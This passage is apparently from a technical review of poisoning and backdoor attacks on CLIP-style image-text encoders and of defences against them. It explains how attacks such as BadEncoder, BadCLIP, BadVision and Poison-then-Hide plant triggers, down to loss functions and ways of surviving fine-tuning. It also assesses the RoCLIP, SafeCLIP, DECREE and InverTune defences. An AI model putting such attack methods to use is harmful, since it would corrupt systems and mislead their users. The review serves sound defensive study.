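Huang and colleagues also ran the detector on Conceptual Captions without adding any poison. Among the highest-scoring images, they noticed several similar pictures with the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon." The dataset contains 798 such pictures, about 0.03% of the total, which is three times the poisoning rate needed for a patch backdoor. Nobody seems to have planted them, but Huang and colleagues suspected that the cake had become an accidental trigger and that a public OpenCLIP model had learned it too.

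To test this, they computed a pattern that moves the embedding of any image towards the cake caption. The pattern worked 92.4% of the time on their own model and 98.9% on the OpenCLIP model when placed on ImageNet photos. They repeated the search on their own model with a great white shark as the target, and those patterns worked only 45.4% and 13.1% of the time.

The comparison is not entirely fair because the cake search started from a cake picture, while the shark searches started from random noise. The OpenCLIP model had also trained on Conceptual 12M, a different dataset from the one in which Huang and colleagues counted the 798 cakes. And if the pattern covers much of a photo, a model that labels the result a cake is hardly wrong. The cakes are repeated in the data, and both models respond strongly to the pattern, but this only suggests a backdoor. A better test would paste a small,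 unaltered cake picture onto other photos, then check whether the effect disappears in a model trained without those 798 pairs.

### RoCLIP: captions from a pool

Training on everything avoids the risk of discarding useful data. Yang and colleagues designed RoCLIP around their observation that ordinary pairs become similar quickly in early training, because thousands of pairs about dogs all push the encoders the same way. A cat photo with a basketball caption has no such support and lags behind. RoCLIP uses the lag to separate photos from false captions:

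1. Keep a pool of caption embeddings, equal to 2% of the dataset, and keep replacing the oldest with new ones.
2. In every third pass through the data, match each image with the most similar caption in the pool instead of its own. A cat photo will usually get a caption about a cat.
3. In the other passes, use the normal contrastive loss.
4. Throughout, crop, blur and recolour the images at random, and swap, delete or replace words in the captions.

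In training on a million image-text pairs from Conceptual Captions, RoCLIP reduced the number of photos for which targeted poisoning succeeded from 15 of 16 to two. It also reduced the success rate of a patch backdoor from 78% to zero. Yang and colleagues describe RoCLIP's zero-shot accuracy as similar to CLIP's, but on ImageNet it was 6.6%, compared with 9.6% for CLIP. Linear-probe accuracy improved on nearly every test set.

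The random alterations, not the pool, produced that improvement. In a smaller test on 100,000 pairs, the alterations alone raised a linear probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photos in ten classes, from 62.1% to 72.9%, but adding the pool lowered it to 67.1%. The alterations alone also cut the success rate of targeted poisoning from 75% to 12.5%, and adding the pool cut it to zero. A developer could therefore get much of the protection, and better accuracy, from ordinary augmentation alone.

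To defend against heavier poisoning, Yang and colleagues used the pool in every second pass. With 1% of the data poisoned, targeted attacks then succeeded only 12.5% of the time, but the models lost accuracy on some tasks. In the team's later experiments on 3 million pairs, this setting lowered average zero-shot accuracy across ten test sets by 9.7 points and probe accuracy by 8.3. Part of the loss may come from shorter training, since RoCLIP trained for 24 passes and CLIP for 48.

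### SafeCLIP: keeping suspicious pairs apart

RoCLIP still trains on every false pair in most passes. Its developers at first believed that poison had to be trained on repeatedly to take hold. Later in 2023 they reported that one pass can be enough, and they built SafeCLIP to keep suspicious pairs apart from the beginning. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, also wanted to avoid two drawbacks of ordinary similarity filters, which need a clean encoder and a cut-off that differs from attack to attack. SafeCLIP computes similarities with the model it is training:

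1. For five passes, train the encoders separately, so that cat photos gather near cat photos and basketball captions near basketball captions.
2. Make one pass with the contrastive loss at a hundredth of the usual learning rate. This loosely connects images with captions.
3. Compute every pair's similarity and fit two overlapping bell curves to the results. A pair counts as safe if it belongs to the higher curve with a probability above 90%.
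4. Train with the contrastive loss on safe pairs only. For the risky ones, go on training each encoder separately, so the images and texts still contribute something.
5. After each pass, recalculate the similarities and let the safe set grow by 1% of the data.

In a test on a million pairs, the method initially classed only 11.4% as safe, and almost none of those were poisoned. After 64 passes, the safe set had grown to 80% of the data. On 3 million pairs, targeted poisoning succeeded on none of 16 photos, down from 15, and the success rates of four kinds of backdoor attack fell to between 0% and 0.3%. Average accuracy across ten test sets rose slightly, although accuracy on ImageNet dropped from 19.4% to 18.2%. Each pass takes about a tenth longer than normal, and training also needs six preparatory passes.

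The filtering is sensitive to the number of slow passes in step 2. With one pass, 0.09% of the poisoned pairs ended up in the safe set. With none, 12.3% did, because the model couldn't yet distinguish matching captions from mismatched ones. With two, 6.8% did, because the model had begun to learn the false pairs.

### Independent tests and adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed to beat a particular defence. Yang and colleagues tried to get past RoCLIP by choosing wrong classes that resemble the right ones, such as labelling a dog as a cat, and report that the defence still worked. To attack SafeCLIP, they targeted its separate training of the image encoder by putting triggers on correctly captioned pictures. In a test on a million pairs, SafeCLIP put 94.5% of those pictures in its risky set, and the trigger never worked against a linear probe.

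Huang and colleagues got much worse results when they ran both defences on their 2.3 million pairs. The table shows attack success rates on a ResNet-50 model for both defences and for their own method of filtering and retraining.

| Attack | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | Filter and retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 100% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch with truthful captions | 95.0% | 0% | 19.9% | 0% |
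| Colour filter | 78.7% | 14.6% | 54.5% | 9.6% |
| Faint overlay | 75.9% | 51.4% | 53.6% | 0.6% |
| One targeted photo | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| ImageNet accuracy, range over these runs | 16.7–17.1% | 12.2–15.2% | 16.7–17.6% | 15.8–16.7% |

The bottom attack used a single photo, so 100% and 0% only mean that it worked or didn't. The other gaps are too large to dismiss. SafeCLIP's developers had reported 0.3% for a faint overlay on almost the same data. In this study, SafeCLIP's poison detection had an AUC of only 0.57 for the overlay, so it would have treated much of the poison as safe. Huang and colleagues had an interest in showing their own method was better, but they used the settings SafeCLIP's developers recommend.

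ToxicTextCLIP, the attack with carefully chosen captions, also succeeds against both defences. Yao and colleagues repeated their tests with each defence in place, again using a million pairs per dataset and 24 photos. For the trigger attacks, they counted how often a query containing the trigger returned a boat first.

| Attack | Data | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted photos, older method | Conceptual Captions | 62.5% | 33.3% | 25.0% |
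| Targeted photos, ToxicTextCLIP | Conceptual Captions | 95.8% | 70.8% | 64.2% |
| Targeted photos, ToxicTextCLIP | YFCC | 91.7% | 75.0% | 54.2% |
| Rare string as trigger | Conceptual Captions | 92.7% | 48.2% | 29.7% |
| Sentence as trigger | Conceptual Captions | 98.7% | 91.2% | 61.0% |

(The 64.2% must be a mistake, because 15 of 24 photos would give 62.5% and 16 would give 66.7%.) Both defences weaken the attack, SafeCLIP more so, but neither brings its success rate close to the near-zero rates in the original papers. Even the older method succeeded on a quarter of its photos against SafeCLIP. The conditions were harder, with 0.084% of the data poisoned instead of 0.05%, and training lasted only ten passes.

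Yao and colleagues did not adapt their captions to either defence, so an attacker who knew which one the developer used might do even better. They also did not test the outlier detector, which scores images. A text trigger can appear in the captions of ordinary boat pictures, so the detector may find nothing unusual unless someone also applies it to the captions.

The adaptive test of the outlier detector was weak. Huang and colleagues let the attacker control training and add a penalty for high outlier scores, but the poison became easier to detect, with the AUC rising from 0.9986 to 1, most likely because the attack was badly designed. The later BadCLIP++ places its triggered images close to images of real bananas, which could make them less isolated.

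### Evidence at billions of pairs

The largest dataset in any of these tests is Conceptual 12M, on which the outlier detector scored an AUC of 0.995 for the patch and 0.897 for the patch with truthful captions. LAION-400M is over thirty times as large. Newer work still tests on datasets much smaller than LAION-400M. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) also uses Conceptual Captions, and smaller sets such as 80,000 captioned images from COCO.

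Scoring should scale well because the detector compares each image with a fixed-size sample. At the reported speed, four processors would need about two days to score 400 million pairs. Training a second model would take far more compute, since OpenAI's largest Vision Transformer took 12 days on 256 processors.

In its developers' tests, SafeCLIP removed a larger share of the poison as the dataset grew from 100,000 pairs to a million, and they expect it to protect large datasets. But its schedule depends on many passes through the data, and Google DeepMind's run on 100 billion pairs made only one pass. A single slow pass over billions of pairs also changes the weights many more times than a pass over a million, and in the small test a second pass was already too much.

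A filter's value at this scale also depends on whether a backdoor requires a certain number of poisoned pairs or a certain share of the data, which is not yet known. Suppose 0.01% of 400 million pairs carry a trigger, and a filter catches all but 2,000 of them, or 95%. If the number matters, 2,000 is plenty, because Carlini and Terzis planted a backdoor with 300. If the share matters, the attack would probably fail, because the remaining 0.0005% is a twentieth of the share they used. A filter that performs very well on 3 million pairs therefore may or may not prevent a backdoor at web scale.

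Testing these defences at web scale would require planting known poison in a dataset of at least several hundred million image-text pairs, varying the amount, and training models with and without each defence. The attackers should know the defence and be free to adapt to it. Each setting needs several runs, and the accuracy tests should include rare concepts and languages. Few organisations could pay for this. Studying how the defences harm clean data would cost much less because it requires no poisoning. A research group could run an outlier detector on the embeddings of an existing public model and check which concepts, languages and regions it would remove from LAION's data.

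## Backdoors placed in a finished encoder

An attacker can retrain a clean encoder and publish the altered weights, signing the file like any other publisher. The attacker then doesn't have to get poisoned image-text pairs past crawlers, filters and defences such as SafeCLIP. But the backdoor has to work in systems the attacker knows nothing about, even if their developers train the encoder further.

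In *BadEncoder*, Jinyuan Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) designed an attack that places a backdoor in a finished encoder. The attacker is either the encoder's original provider or a third party who republishes someone else's encoder. (Chao Jia, who led the work on ALIGN, is a different researcher.)

### BadEncoder's objective

The attacker needs a clean image encoder, some ordinary images without labels, and at least one reference image, which shows the thing that triggered images should pass for. For the ivory seller, the reference image could be a photo of a plastic figurine and the trigger a yellow sticker. With one trigger and one reference image, the attack minimises this loss:

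$$
L=-\operatorname{mean}_x\left[\cos\left(f'(x\oplus b),f'(r)\right)\right]-\lambda_1\cos\left(f'(r),f(r)\right)-\lambda_2\operatorname{mean}_x\left[\cos\left(f'(x),f(x)\right)\right]
$$

Here $f$ is the clean encoder and $f'$ is the altered one, which starts as a copy of $f$. The reference image is $r$, and $x\oplus b$ is an ordinary image $x$ with the trigger $b$ on it. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ scale the last two terms.

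The first term moves the embedding of every triggered image towards that of the reference image. The middle term keeps the reference image's embedding where the clean encoder put it. Without this term, the embeddings of the stickered carvings and the figurine could converge in a region that no classifier associates with plastic figurines. The last term keeps the embeddings of ordinary images in place, so that people who try out the encoder notice nothing. It also keeps the image encoder compatible with CLIP's text encoder, which this attack does not change.

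Jia and colleagues checked that all three terms matter by removing one at a time. They used a small encoder they had trained on CIFAR-10's tiny photos, with a classifier for ten kinds of animal and vehicle on top. The attack success rate is the share of test images with the trigger that the classifier assigns to the attacker's class. The classifier's accuracy was 76.1% with a clean encoder.

| Term left out | Attack success rate | Accuracy on ordinary images |
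|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| Triggered images move to the reference image | 9.5% | 76.5% |
| The reference image stays in place | 59.2% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary images stay in place | 9.1% | 50.1% |

The term removed in the last row is only there to hide the attack, but without it the encoder became so poor that the classifier no longer recognised the reference image and gave the triggered images the same wrong label.

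BadEncoder's main weakness is its dependence on the reference image. The attack makes the encoder represent a triggered image much like a chosen reference image, so its success depends on the downstream classifier labelling the reference image correctly. Jia and colleagues tried three photos of trucks from the web. The attack's success rate was 99.7% with one photo, but 11.6% and 0.2% with the other two, which the classifier mislabelled. An attacker can reduce this risk by using several reference images at once. With all three photos, the success rate was 99.2%.

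The attack depends less on the choice of ordinary images. When Jia and colleagues used photos of food, which look nothing like the encoder's training data, the attack still succeeded between 84.8% and 98.2% of the time, depending on the task. An attacker with only unrelated images can therefore do much of what the original developer could.

### Results on OpenAI's CLIP

Jia and colleagues then attacked the CLIP image encoder that OpenAI had released. They had no access to OpenAI's training pairs, so they made 200 passes over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photos. Counting repeats, that is 10 million images, less than a thousandth of the number in OpenAI's training run. The trigger was a white square covering about 5% of the picture.

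The table covers both ways of building a classifier on the backdoored encoder. The trained classifiers are small networks fitted to the image embeddings. The last two columns give the share of images with the white square that received the attacker's label.

| Task | Classifier | Accuracy, clean encoder | Accuracy, altered encoder | Attacker's label, clean encoder | Attacker's label, altered encoder |
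|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Trained | 82.4% | 82.1% | 5.4% | 99.3% |
| Animals and vehicles | Trained | 97.1% | 96.7% | 10.0% | 99.8% |
| House numbers | Trained | 70.6% | 70.3% | 20.8% | 99.99% |
| Traffic signs | Zero-shot | 29.8% | 29.8% | 2.0% | 99.8% |
| Animals and vehicles | Zero-shot | 94.6% | 92.8% | 10.1% | 99.96% |
| House numbers | Zero-shot | 11.7% | 11.2% | 53.6% | 100% |

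The bottom row is weak evidence that the attack works. CLIP reads house numbers hardly better than chance without training on them, and the clean encoder already labeled over half of the images with a white square as zero. In the other rows, the attack has a large effect and lowers accuracy by at most 1.8 points. An attacker who can edit the weights also succeeds much more reliably than Carlini and Terzis did with a few hundred poisoned pairs.

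Each attack on CLIP targeted one class in one task, so the table does not show a single encoder corrupting six systems. Jia and colleagues tested several targets at once only on their small encoder, where they planted three triggers for three tasks. The success rates were 93.4% for traffic signs and 100% for the other two, so the method can attack several targets at once, but nobody showed this for CLIP.

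They also found that accuracy changes very little in systems the attacker didn't target, but they didn't measure how those systems respond to the trigger. Those systems presumably treat a triggered image as a picture of a truck, or whatever the reference image shows. A system that sorts vehicles would then make an error, and one that looks for tumours would behave unpredictably.

### Surviving further training

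BadEncoder tested its attack on classifiers built on a frozen encoder. A developer who fine-tunes the encoder on clean pairs may erase a backdoor, because those pairs contradict the associations the attacker trained into it. BadCLIP (Liang et al., 2024) is designed to avoid that contradiction. The attacker starts with the weights of a clean CLIP model, fine-tunes both encoders on data that includes poisoned pairs, and publishes the result.

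Liang and colleagues observe that a backdoor is harder to detect if it needs only a small change to the weights, and that clean training can't easily overwrite it if the poisoned examples resemble the clean ones. To meet both conditions, they compute the trigger on the unaltered model before any poisoning. To make the model treat any image with the trigger as a banana, they look for a pattern that moves images close to descriptions of bananas and photographs of real ones, and away from what the images actually show.

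Because the pattern already moves images most of the way toward "banana", training only has to change the model slightly. Later fine-tuning on clean photos of bananas is then less likely to separate the trigger from the word "banana", since the encoder places the triggered images among the clean ones. In the ideal case that Liang and colleagues describe, the pattern would fool the original model without any change to its weights. It would then be an adversarial perturbation rather than a trigger, so BadCLIP's trigger lies somewhere between the two.

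BadCLIP's success rate after fine-tuning meant to clean the CLIP model was 45.3 percentage points higher than that of the leading earlier attacks. Such fine-tuning uses broadly the same kind of data as the original training, so the result doesn't show that the backdoor would survive months of training for a very different task.

BadCLIP++, a 2026 attack from the same group, becomes an attack on weights when the attacker also controls training and publishes the resulting encoder. Controlling training raised the success rate on the unmodified checkpoint by only about one percentage point, but it is meant to make the backdoor survive attempts to remove it.

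### An assistant that inherits the fault

BadVision (Liu and Zhang, 2025) targets the encoder's detailed features, because a vision-language model uses more than the short embedding. The attacker computes a faint trigger pattern and retrains the encoder so that images with the pattern produce the features of an image the attacker chose.

The attacker does not alter the language model, which still describes whatever the encoder's features represent, as it was trained to do. If the features of a street scene with the trigger match those of the attacker's picture, the assistant describes the attacker's picture, fluently and without expressing doubt. Liu and Zhang report success rates above 99% for such targeted errors. LLaVA's developers kept their encoder frozen, so training an assistant in this way would not have repaired the fault.

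This is the clearest case of an inherited backdoor in the literature. It requires the assistant to use the attacker's copy of the encoder and leave the encoder's weights unchanged. Qwen3-VL's developers trained SigLIP 2's weights further, so they would have met only the first condition if their copy had been tampered with.

### A backdoor that fine-tuning switches on

*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that appears only after a developer fine-tunes the encoder on clean data for a new task. The published encoder doesn't respond to the trigger, so a test of the downloaded file would find nothing, even with the correct trigger.

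Most earlier attacks assumed that the victim would freeze part of the network or work on a task much like the original one. The success rate of one such attack, Latent Backdoor, fell from 99% to 0% when the victim trained every layer. Jin and colleagues aim for a backdoor that survives such training. Their attacker must guess what task the encoder will be used for and which class matters, then collect some images of that kind. To attack a system for detecting pneumonia, for example, the attacker would need some chest X-rays.

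The design has three stages. The attacker first makes several fine-tuned copies of the encoder to stand in for the victim's future model, and computes a trigger that works on the copies but not on the original. They then train the encoder on the expected task and the backdoor together. Finally, they train it to stop responding to the trigger while keeping its weights close to the original ones.

Teaching the encoder the honest task along with the backdoor seems to let the backdoor survive fine-tuning. If the encoder has already learned the task, the victim's training has less to change, so it is less likely to overwrite the features on which the backdoor depends. Jin and colleagues saved versions of an encoder that had learned the task to different degrees, and those that had learned it better tended to have stronger backdoors after fine-tuning (a correlation of 0.54). Learning the task isn't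 enough by itself. An older attack also taught the encoder much of the task, reaching 68% accuracy, but succeeded only 12% of the time. Simpler triggers also failed, even when the encoder had learned them thoroughly before release.

In the hardest test, the attacker prepared the encoder with one collection of aerial photographs and the victim fine-tuned it on another, with "parking lot" as the target class. The flip rate is stricter than an ordinary success rate because it excludes real parking lots and counts only images that the model would otherwise have classified as something else. DINOv2 is an encoder trained on images alone.

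| Encoder | Accuracy on ordinary images | Images given the attacker's label | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.0% | 94.1% | 87.5% |
| CLIP | 92.3% | 61.0% | 48.9% |
| DINOv2 | 91.3% | 55.8% | 39.7% |

In this test, every earlier targeted attack on CLIP flipped fewer than 1% of images. But the result for CLIP comes from five runs and is uncertain by about 17 points either way. The test also used a checkpoint that didn't come from OpenAI. Judging by its name, it was a version of CLIP's image encoder that someone had already fine-tuned to classify ImageNet. Jin and colleagues suspect that CLIP resists the attack better than the ResNet-50 because benign fine-tuning changes CLIP's embeddings more.

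The choice of measure matters most in the medical test, where the classes are "tumour" and "no tumour" and the attacker wants "no tumour". On CLIP, 73.3% of triggered tissue slides received that label, but this counts healthy slides that the model would have classified correctly anyway. Latent Backdoor's results on a ResNet-50 show how misleading this looser measure can be, with a score of 57.0% but a flip rate of 1.9%.

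The evidence that the backdoor is dormant is also weaker than it looks. With a ResNet-50 and aerial photos, the attack's success rate rose from 0.01% before fine-tuning to 87.1% after it. But before fine-tuning, the model identified only 2.1% of ordinary aerial photos correctly, about what guessing among the 45 classes would give. A model that can't recognise a parking lot would rarely give that label to any photo, with or without a backdoor.

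The attacker has to guess closely what data the victim will use. A backdoor prepared for house numbers had a flip rate of 45.2% when the victim used similar pictures of house numbers. The rate fell to 0.04% when the victim fine-tuned the encoder on handwritten digits, even though these have the same ten classes. A hospital that adapts a public encoder to a common kind of scan is therefore a plausible victim, while a team with an unusual task is a much less plausible one unless the attacker knows its plans.

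### One audit, several kinds of system

Each attack's reported success rate comes from tests that its designers chose. Xiang and colleagues studied what the same tampered checkpoint does in other systems. They reproduced five published backdoors, froze each checkpoint, and changed only the system around it. They call this method Deployment-Interface Footprint Evaluation (DIFE).

Xiang and colleagues first check whether each combination of trigger, goal and system can be tested. The system must be able to receive the trigger and produce what the attacker wants. A classifier that takes only images can't receive a trigger word, so they mark that combination as not applicable. A zero would suggest that an attack had been tried and had failed.

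The five backdoors are BadEncoder, BadCLIP, Carlini and Terzis's patch, the poisoned captions of ToxicTextCLIP, and an unrelated attack by Bai and colleagues, also called BadCLIP, that combines a specially trained prompt with an image trigger. Most of the tests use CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so a success rate near 10% in the classification columns means the attack had no effect.

| Backdoor | Zero-shot classification | Classifier on image embeddings | Image-text retrieval |
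|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 99.98% | 99.96% | 0.01% |
| BadCLIP (Liang) | 99.94% | 99.92% | 0.01% |
| Patch (Carlini and Terzis) | 100% | 100% | 0.01% |
| BadCLIP (Bai) | 9.7% | 100% | 0.10% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 9.7% | Not applicable | 0.09% |

Three of the checkpoints control a classifier almost completely but barely affect retrieval. To find out which part of the model was responsible, Xiang and colleagues separated each tampered checkpoint's encoders and combined them with those of a clean CLIP.

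| Backdoor | Both encoders clean | Only the image encoder tampered | Only the text encoder tampered | Both tampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 9.9% | 99.98% | 9.9% | 99.98% |
| BadCLIP (Liang) | 9.9% | 99.93% | 9.9% | 99.94% |
| Patch (Carlini and Terzis) | 9.9% | 99.99% | 9.9% | 100% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.09% |

BadEncoder changes only the image encoder, so its backdoor has to be there. BadCLIP and the patch attack poison pairs of images and captions, which could have put part of the backdoor in the text encoder but evidently didn't. Anyone who uses only the text encoder from any of these three checkpoints, as Stable Diffusion does with OpenAI's CLIP, would not inherit the backdoor.

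The retrieval column needs more caution, because the trigger probably played no part in that test. Retrieval uses the same image-text score as zero-shot classification, which the three backdoors took over completely, so the score offers no protection. Xiang and colleagues don't state plainly whether the searched collection contained images with the trigger. If it didn't, the test shows only that ordinary photos keep their usual places in the results. In a marketplace where sellers upload their own pictures, a photo with the trigger would probably rise to the top of searches for the attacker's chosen word.

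Bai's attack always worked when the special prompt and the image trigger were both present, and its success fell to chance when either was missing. Yet the table lists 100% success against a classifier on image embeddings, which should not involve a prompt. That figure matches the result of the attack's own test, so the special prompt was probably still in use. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor would affect systems that reuse the embeddings without that prompt.

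Xiang and colleagues conclude from their result for ToxicTextCLIP that poisoned captions don't give an attacker control of the text encoder. Their audit supports a narrower finding, that the reproduced attack was weak. Yao and colleagues reported that a search with the trigger returned the attacker's kind of picture first in 71% to 99% of cases. The reproduced version got its target into the top five in only 7.5% of cases, or 21.5% with the strongest of eight settings. In one test of reordering search results, the attack could hardly have improved the ranking because the target was already first in 98.5% of cases without the trigger. A search of ordinary captioned photos left more room for improvement and still showed no gain.

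### A backdoor in the text encoder

None of the five checkpoints had a fault in the text encoder, so Xiang and colleagues made one that did using BadTextTower, which retrains only that encoder. When a nonsense word is placed before a request for a car, the encoder gives the text nearly the same embedding as a request for an airplane. The training also keeps the embeddings of ordinary text stable and penalises any general similarity between images and the nonsense word, which might otherwise retrieve pictures of every kind.

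The attack succeeded 99.1% of the time with the tampered text encoder and a clean image encoder, but only 0.1% of the time with a clean text encoder and the tampered image encoder. A classifier on image embeddings was practically unaffected. BadEncoder shows the reverse pattern.

Xiang and colleagues also tested BadTextTower in settings closer to real products. They ran 200 car-related searches over 5,000 captioned photos from COCO, 250 of which showed aircraft. The trigger put an aircraft in the top five every time and raised the share of searches with an aircraft in first place by 52.5 percentage points. They then generated 500 groups of six pictures with an untampered image generator, each group including one picture that suited the attacker, and used CLIP to select the best. A clean CLIP selected the attacker's picture in 24.8% of groups, while the tampered one selected it in every group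 when given the trigger. The five older backdoors had no comparable effect. In this last test, their results ranged from a gain of less than one percentage point to a loss of 18.6 points.

A control experiment by Xiang and colleagues shows that a single test can mislead. They trained only the image encoder towards the same goal, and two of the simpler measures were as high as before, at 99.1% and 100%, presumably because the image encoder had learned to place airplanes near the triggered text. A harder test, in which the trigger had to move an airplane to the top of a fixed list, distinguished the two encoders, with a gain of 96.5 points for the tampered text encoder and 21.5 for the tampered image encoder.

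As with any nonsense trigger, the attacker must supply the query or get the word into text that the system uses. This is easy when a program builds queries from product titles or web pages that outsiders write, and difficult when users type their own searches. The audit does not show whether BadTextTower would affect an image generator that uses the text encoder to process its prompts, because the experiment's generator was clean and CLIP was used only to evaluate its pictures.

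All of these checkpoints use ViT-B/32, the smallest Vision Transformer that OpenAI released, and the classification tests use CIFAR-10's ten classes. Repeated runs cover only some of the audit's classification figures, but the pattern is strong enough that another run is unlikely to reverse it. It may not hold for the larger encoders in current assistants, for SigLIP 2 or for a task with a thousand classes, and Xiang and colleagues don't claim that it does.

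### When a linear probe escapes

The audit appears to contradict the first experiment on this kind of backdoor. Carlini and Terzis found that their patch could fool a zero-shot classifier while a linear probe on the same encoder still worked normally. In the audit, a reproduction of their attack fooled a classifier on image embeddings every time.

One difference is the strength of the backdoor. Carlini and Terzis trained from random weights on data with few poisoned pairs, and their patch often failed even on the zero-shot classifier. Xiang and colleagues altered finished encoders until the attack almost always worked. A weak backdoor might move an image's embedding far enough to change the nearest description but not far enough to cross the boundaries a probe has learned from real photos.

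Backdoor strength can't be the whole explanation, however, because a strong backdoor in a finished encoder can still fail against a linear probe. In the BadCLIP++ experiments, the simple patch attack BadNets nearly always fooled the zero-shot classifier of a finished CLIP model but almost never its linear probe. The attack also failed against a probe on a ViT-B/32, the architecture in the audit.

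The remaining difference is the data. Both experiments in which the probe escaped the backdoor used web captions for the poisoning and ImageNet's 1,000 classes for the test. The audit used ten classes, which divide the embedding space into much larger regions, so a triggered image can land in the right region without being very close to real pictures of that class. The audit's three encoders with visual backdoors also classified ordinary CIFAR-10 photos with over 97% accuracy without a trained classifier. That is higher than OpenAI's weights reach, which suggests that the retraining used CIFAR-10 itself. If so, it pulled real airplanes and triggered images towards the same short description, so both would end up in the same place. Web captions for real photographs are far more varied, so triggered images can gather around a word's embedding without being close to real pictures of what the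 word describes.

Nobody has tested this explanation. A test would need one tampered checkpoint and two linear probes, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet. If only the CIFAR-10 probe fails, the cause is the number and kind of classes. If both fail, the cause is how the attacker trained the encoder.

BadCLIP++ and BadEncoder are designed to fool both kinds of classifier by moving the embeddings of triggered images towards those of real pictures of the target, so using a probe is not a general defence. But because a probe can escape a backdoor that fools the other kind of classifier, a developer can't infer how one system will behave from a test of another, even when both use the same encoder weights.

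Whether a backdoor affects a system depends on which encoder's output the system uses and whether outsiders can get a trigger into that encoder's input. The ivory filter takes photos from sellers and descriptions from its operator, so BadEncoder would defeat it but BadTextTower would not. A search tool that takes queries from strangers and pictures from a closed archive would be vulnerable to BadTextTower but not to BadEncoder. A tampered encoder therefore does not necessarily endanger every system built on it, and good behavior in one classifier does not show that the encoder is safe for other uses.

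## Testing and repairing an encoder of unknown history

A developer who downloads a checkpoint can't tell from its accuracy whether someone has planted a backdoor in it. Anyone with the weights can search them for a trigger, and anyone who also has clean images can retrain the encoder to weaken a backdoor. A customer who only sends images to an encoder that another company runs has to screen the images instead.

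### Why tests for classifiers don't suit an encoder

Neural Cleanse, a scanner for ordinary classifiers, computes the smallest pattern for each label that makes the classifier give that label to every image. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, that label is probably an attacker's target.

An encoder has no set list of labels for a scanner to check. In zero-shot classification the user writes the classes, so any sentence could be a backdoor's target. A developer could train a classifier on the encoder and scan that instead, but Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, show that the result depends on the choice of classifier. They planted a backdoor in a small encoder, using a picture of the house number 1 as the target, and trained three classifiers on it.

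| Classifier built on the tampered encoder | Neural Cleanse (alarm above 2) | ABS (alarm above 0.88) |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| Animals and vehicles | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| Traffic signs | 1.49 | 0.36 |

Both scanners flagged only the classifier whose classes included the attacker's target. A developer who doesn't know the target would have to guess which classifier to build.

A third kind of scanner has to be trained on 2,048 clean models and 2,048 tampered ones. Feng and colleagues estimate that making one tampered encoder takes 48 hours, so one machine would need about 11 years to make all the tampered ones.

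### Searching the weights for a trigger

Feng and colleagues built DECREE to scan the encoder itself. It works because a backdoored encoder gives nearly the same embedding to every image with the trigger. In a clean encoder, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of 1,024 random photos was 0.22, and putting a trigger on all of them raised it only to 0.29. In a backdoored encoder, the trigger raised it from 0.24 to 0.99.

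DECREE therefore looks for the smallest pattern that makes many different images look alike to the encoder. It solves

$$
\min_{a,t}\ \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}a_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\left(f(x'_p),f(x'_q)\right)>c
$$

where $t$ is the pattern, $P$ the number of pixels, and $a_i$ the share of pixel $i$ that the pattern replaces, from 0 to 1. The images $x'_1$ to $x'_N$ are ordinary pictures with the pattern on them, $f$ is the encoder, and $c$ is a similarity close to 1. The search starts from a random pattern and adjusts $a$ and $t$ step by step. No label or target appears in the formula.

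DECREE reports a backdoor if a small enough pattern meets the condition. When Jin and colleagues reproduced the method, they set $c$ to 0.99 and reported a backdoor if the pattern replaced less than a tenth of the image. In an image 224 pixels square, a tenth of the area is a square about 71 pixels wide. The 16-pixel patches common in attacks on CLIP are much smaller.

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders, including versions of OpenAI's CLIP image encoder, and report consistently high detection accuracy, even with little or no access to the original training data. They assume a fixed trigger that works on images of every class. A faint overlay that makes up a fifth of every pixel is twice the limit that Jin and colleagues used, so DECREE would miss it unless its search found a smaller pattern with the same effect. DECREE should also find little trace of a backdoor that stays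 dormant until someone fine-tunes the encoder.

DECREE can also raise false alarms. If an ordinary object dominates a clean encoder, as the birthday cake in Conceptual Captions may have done, a small pattern could have the same effect as a planted trigger. DECREE would probably flag that encoder, and the user would still have to decide whether the weakness matters.

### Guessing the target with InverTune

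*InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues) also removes the backdoor, in work presented at a security conference in February 2026. The method requires the weights and 50,000 clean ImageNet images, but no captions or poisoned examples.

1. Compute a universal perturbation that makes the model misread as many images as possible, without choosing what it should read instead.
2. Compare the model's predictions with and without the pattern. The class that gains most is the suspected target.
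3. Reconstruct a trigger by searching for a small pattern that moves images towards that class's description and otherwise changes them little.
4. Find the neurons that react most to the reconstructed trigger, and retrain only those until they react to it as they do to a clean image.

The second step works because a backdoor makes one wrong answer much easier to reach than the others. On a model with a BadCLIP backdoor for "mushroom", the pattern raised the number of test photos classified as mushrooms from 6 to 48,623 out of 50,000. The signal was much weaker with BadEncoder, where the number rose from 422 to 2,522, but this gain was still seven times that of the next class, pillows.

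After the repair, the success rate of six attacks on CLIP's ResNet-50 was between 0.02% and 1.02%. BadCLIP's success rate fell from 98.4% to 0.5%, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 58.3% to 55.3%. The ViT-B/32's accuracy fell more, from 61.0% to 54.8%.

InverTune still uses a list of labels, the 1,000 ImageNet classes, although it doesn't try them one by one. Sun and colleagues deliberately supplied wrong classes to test what happens when it picks the wrong one. With "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the attack's success rate fell to 1.0%, but with "bee" it stayed at 78.9%. They argue that ImageNet's classes are varied enough to include something close to almost any target. That is plausible for animals and household objects, but much less so for a brand, a person's name or a political slogan.

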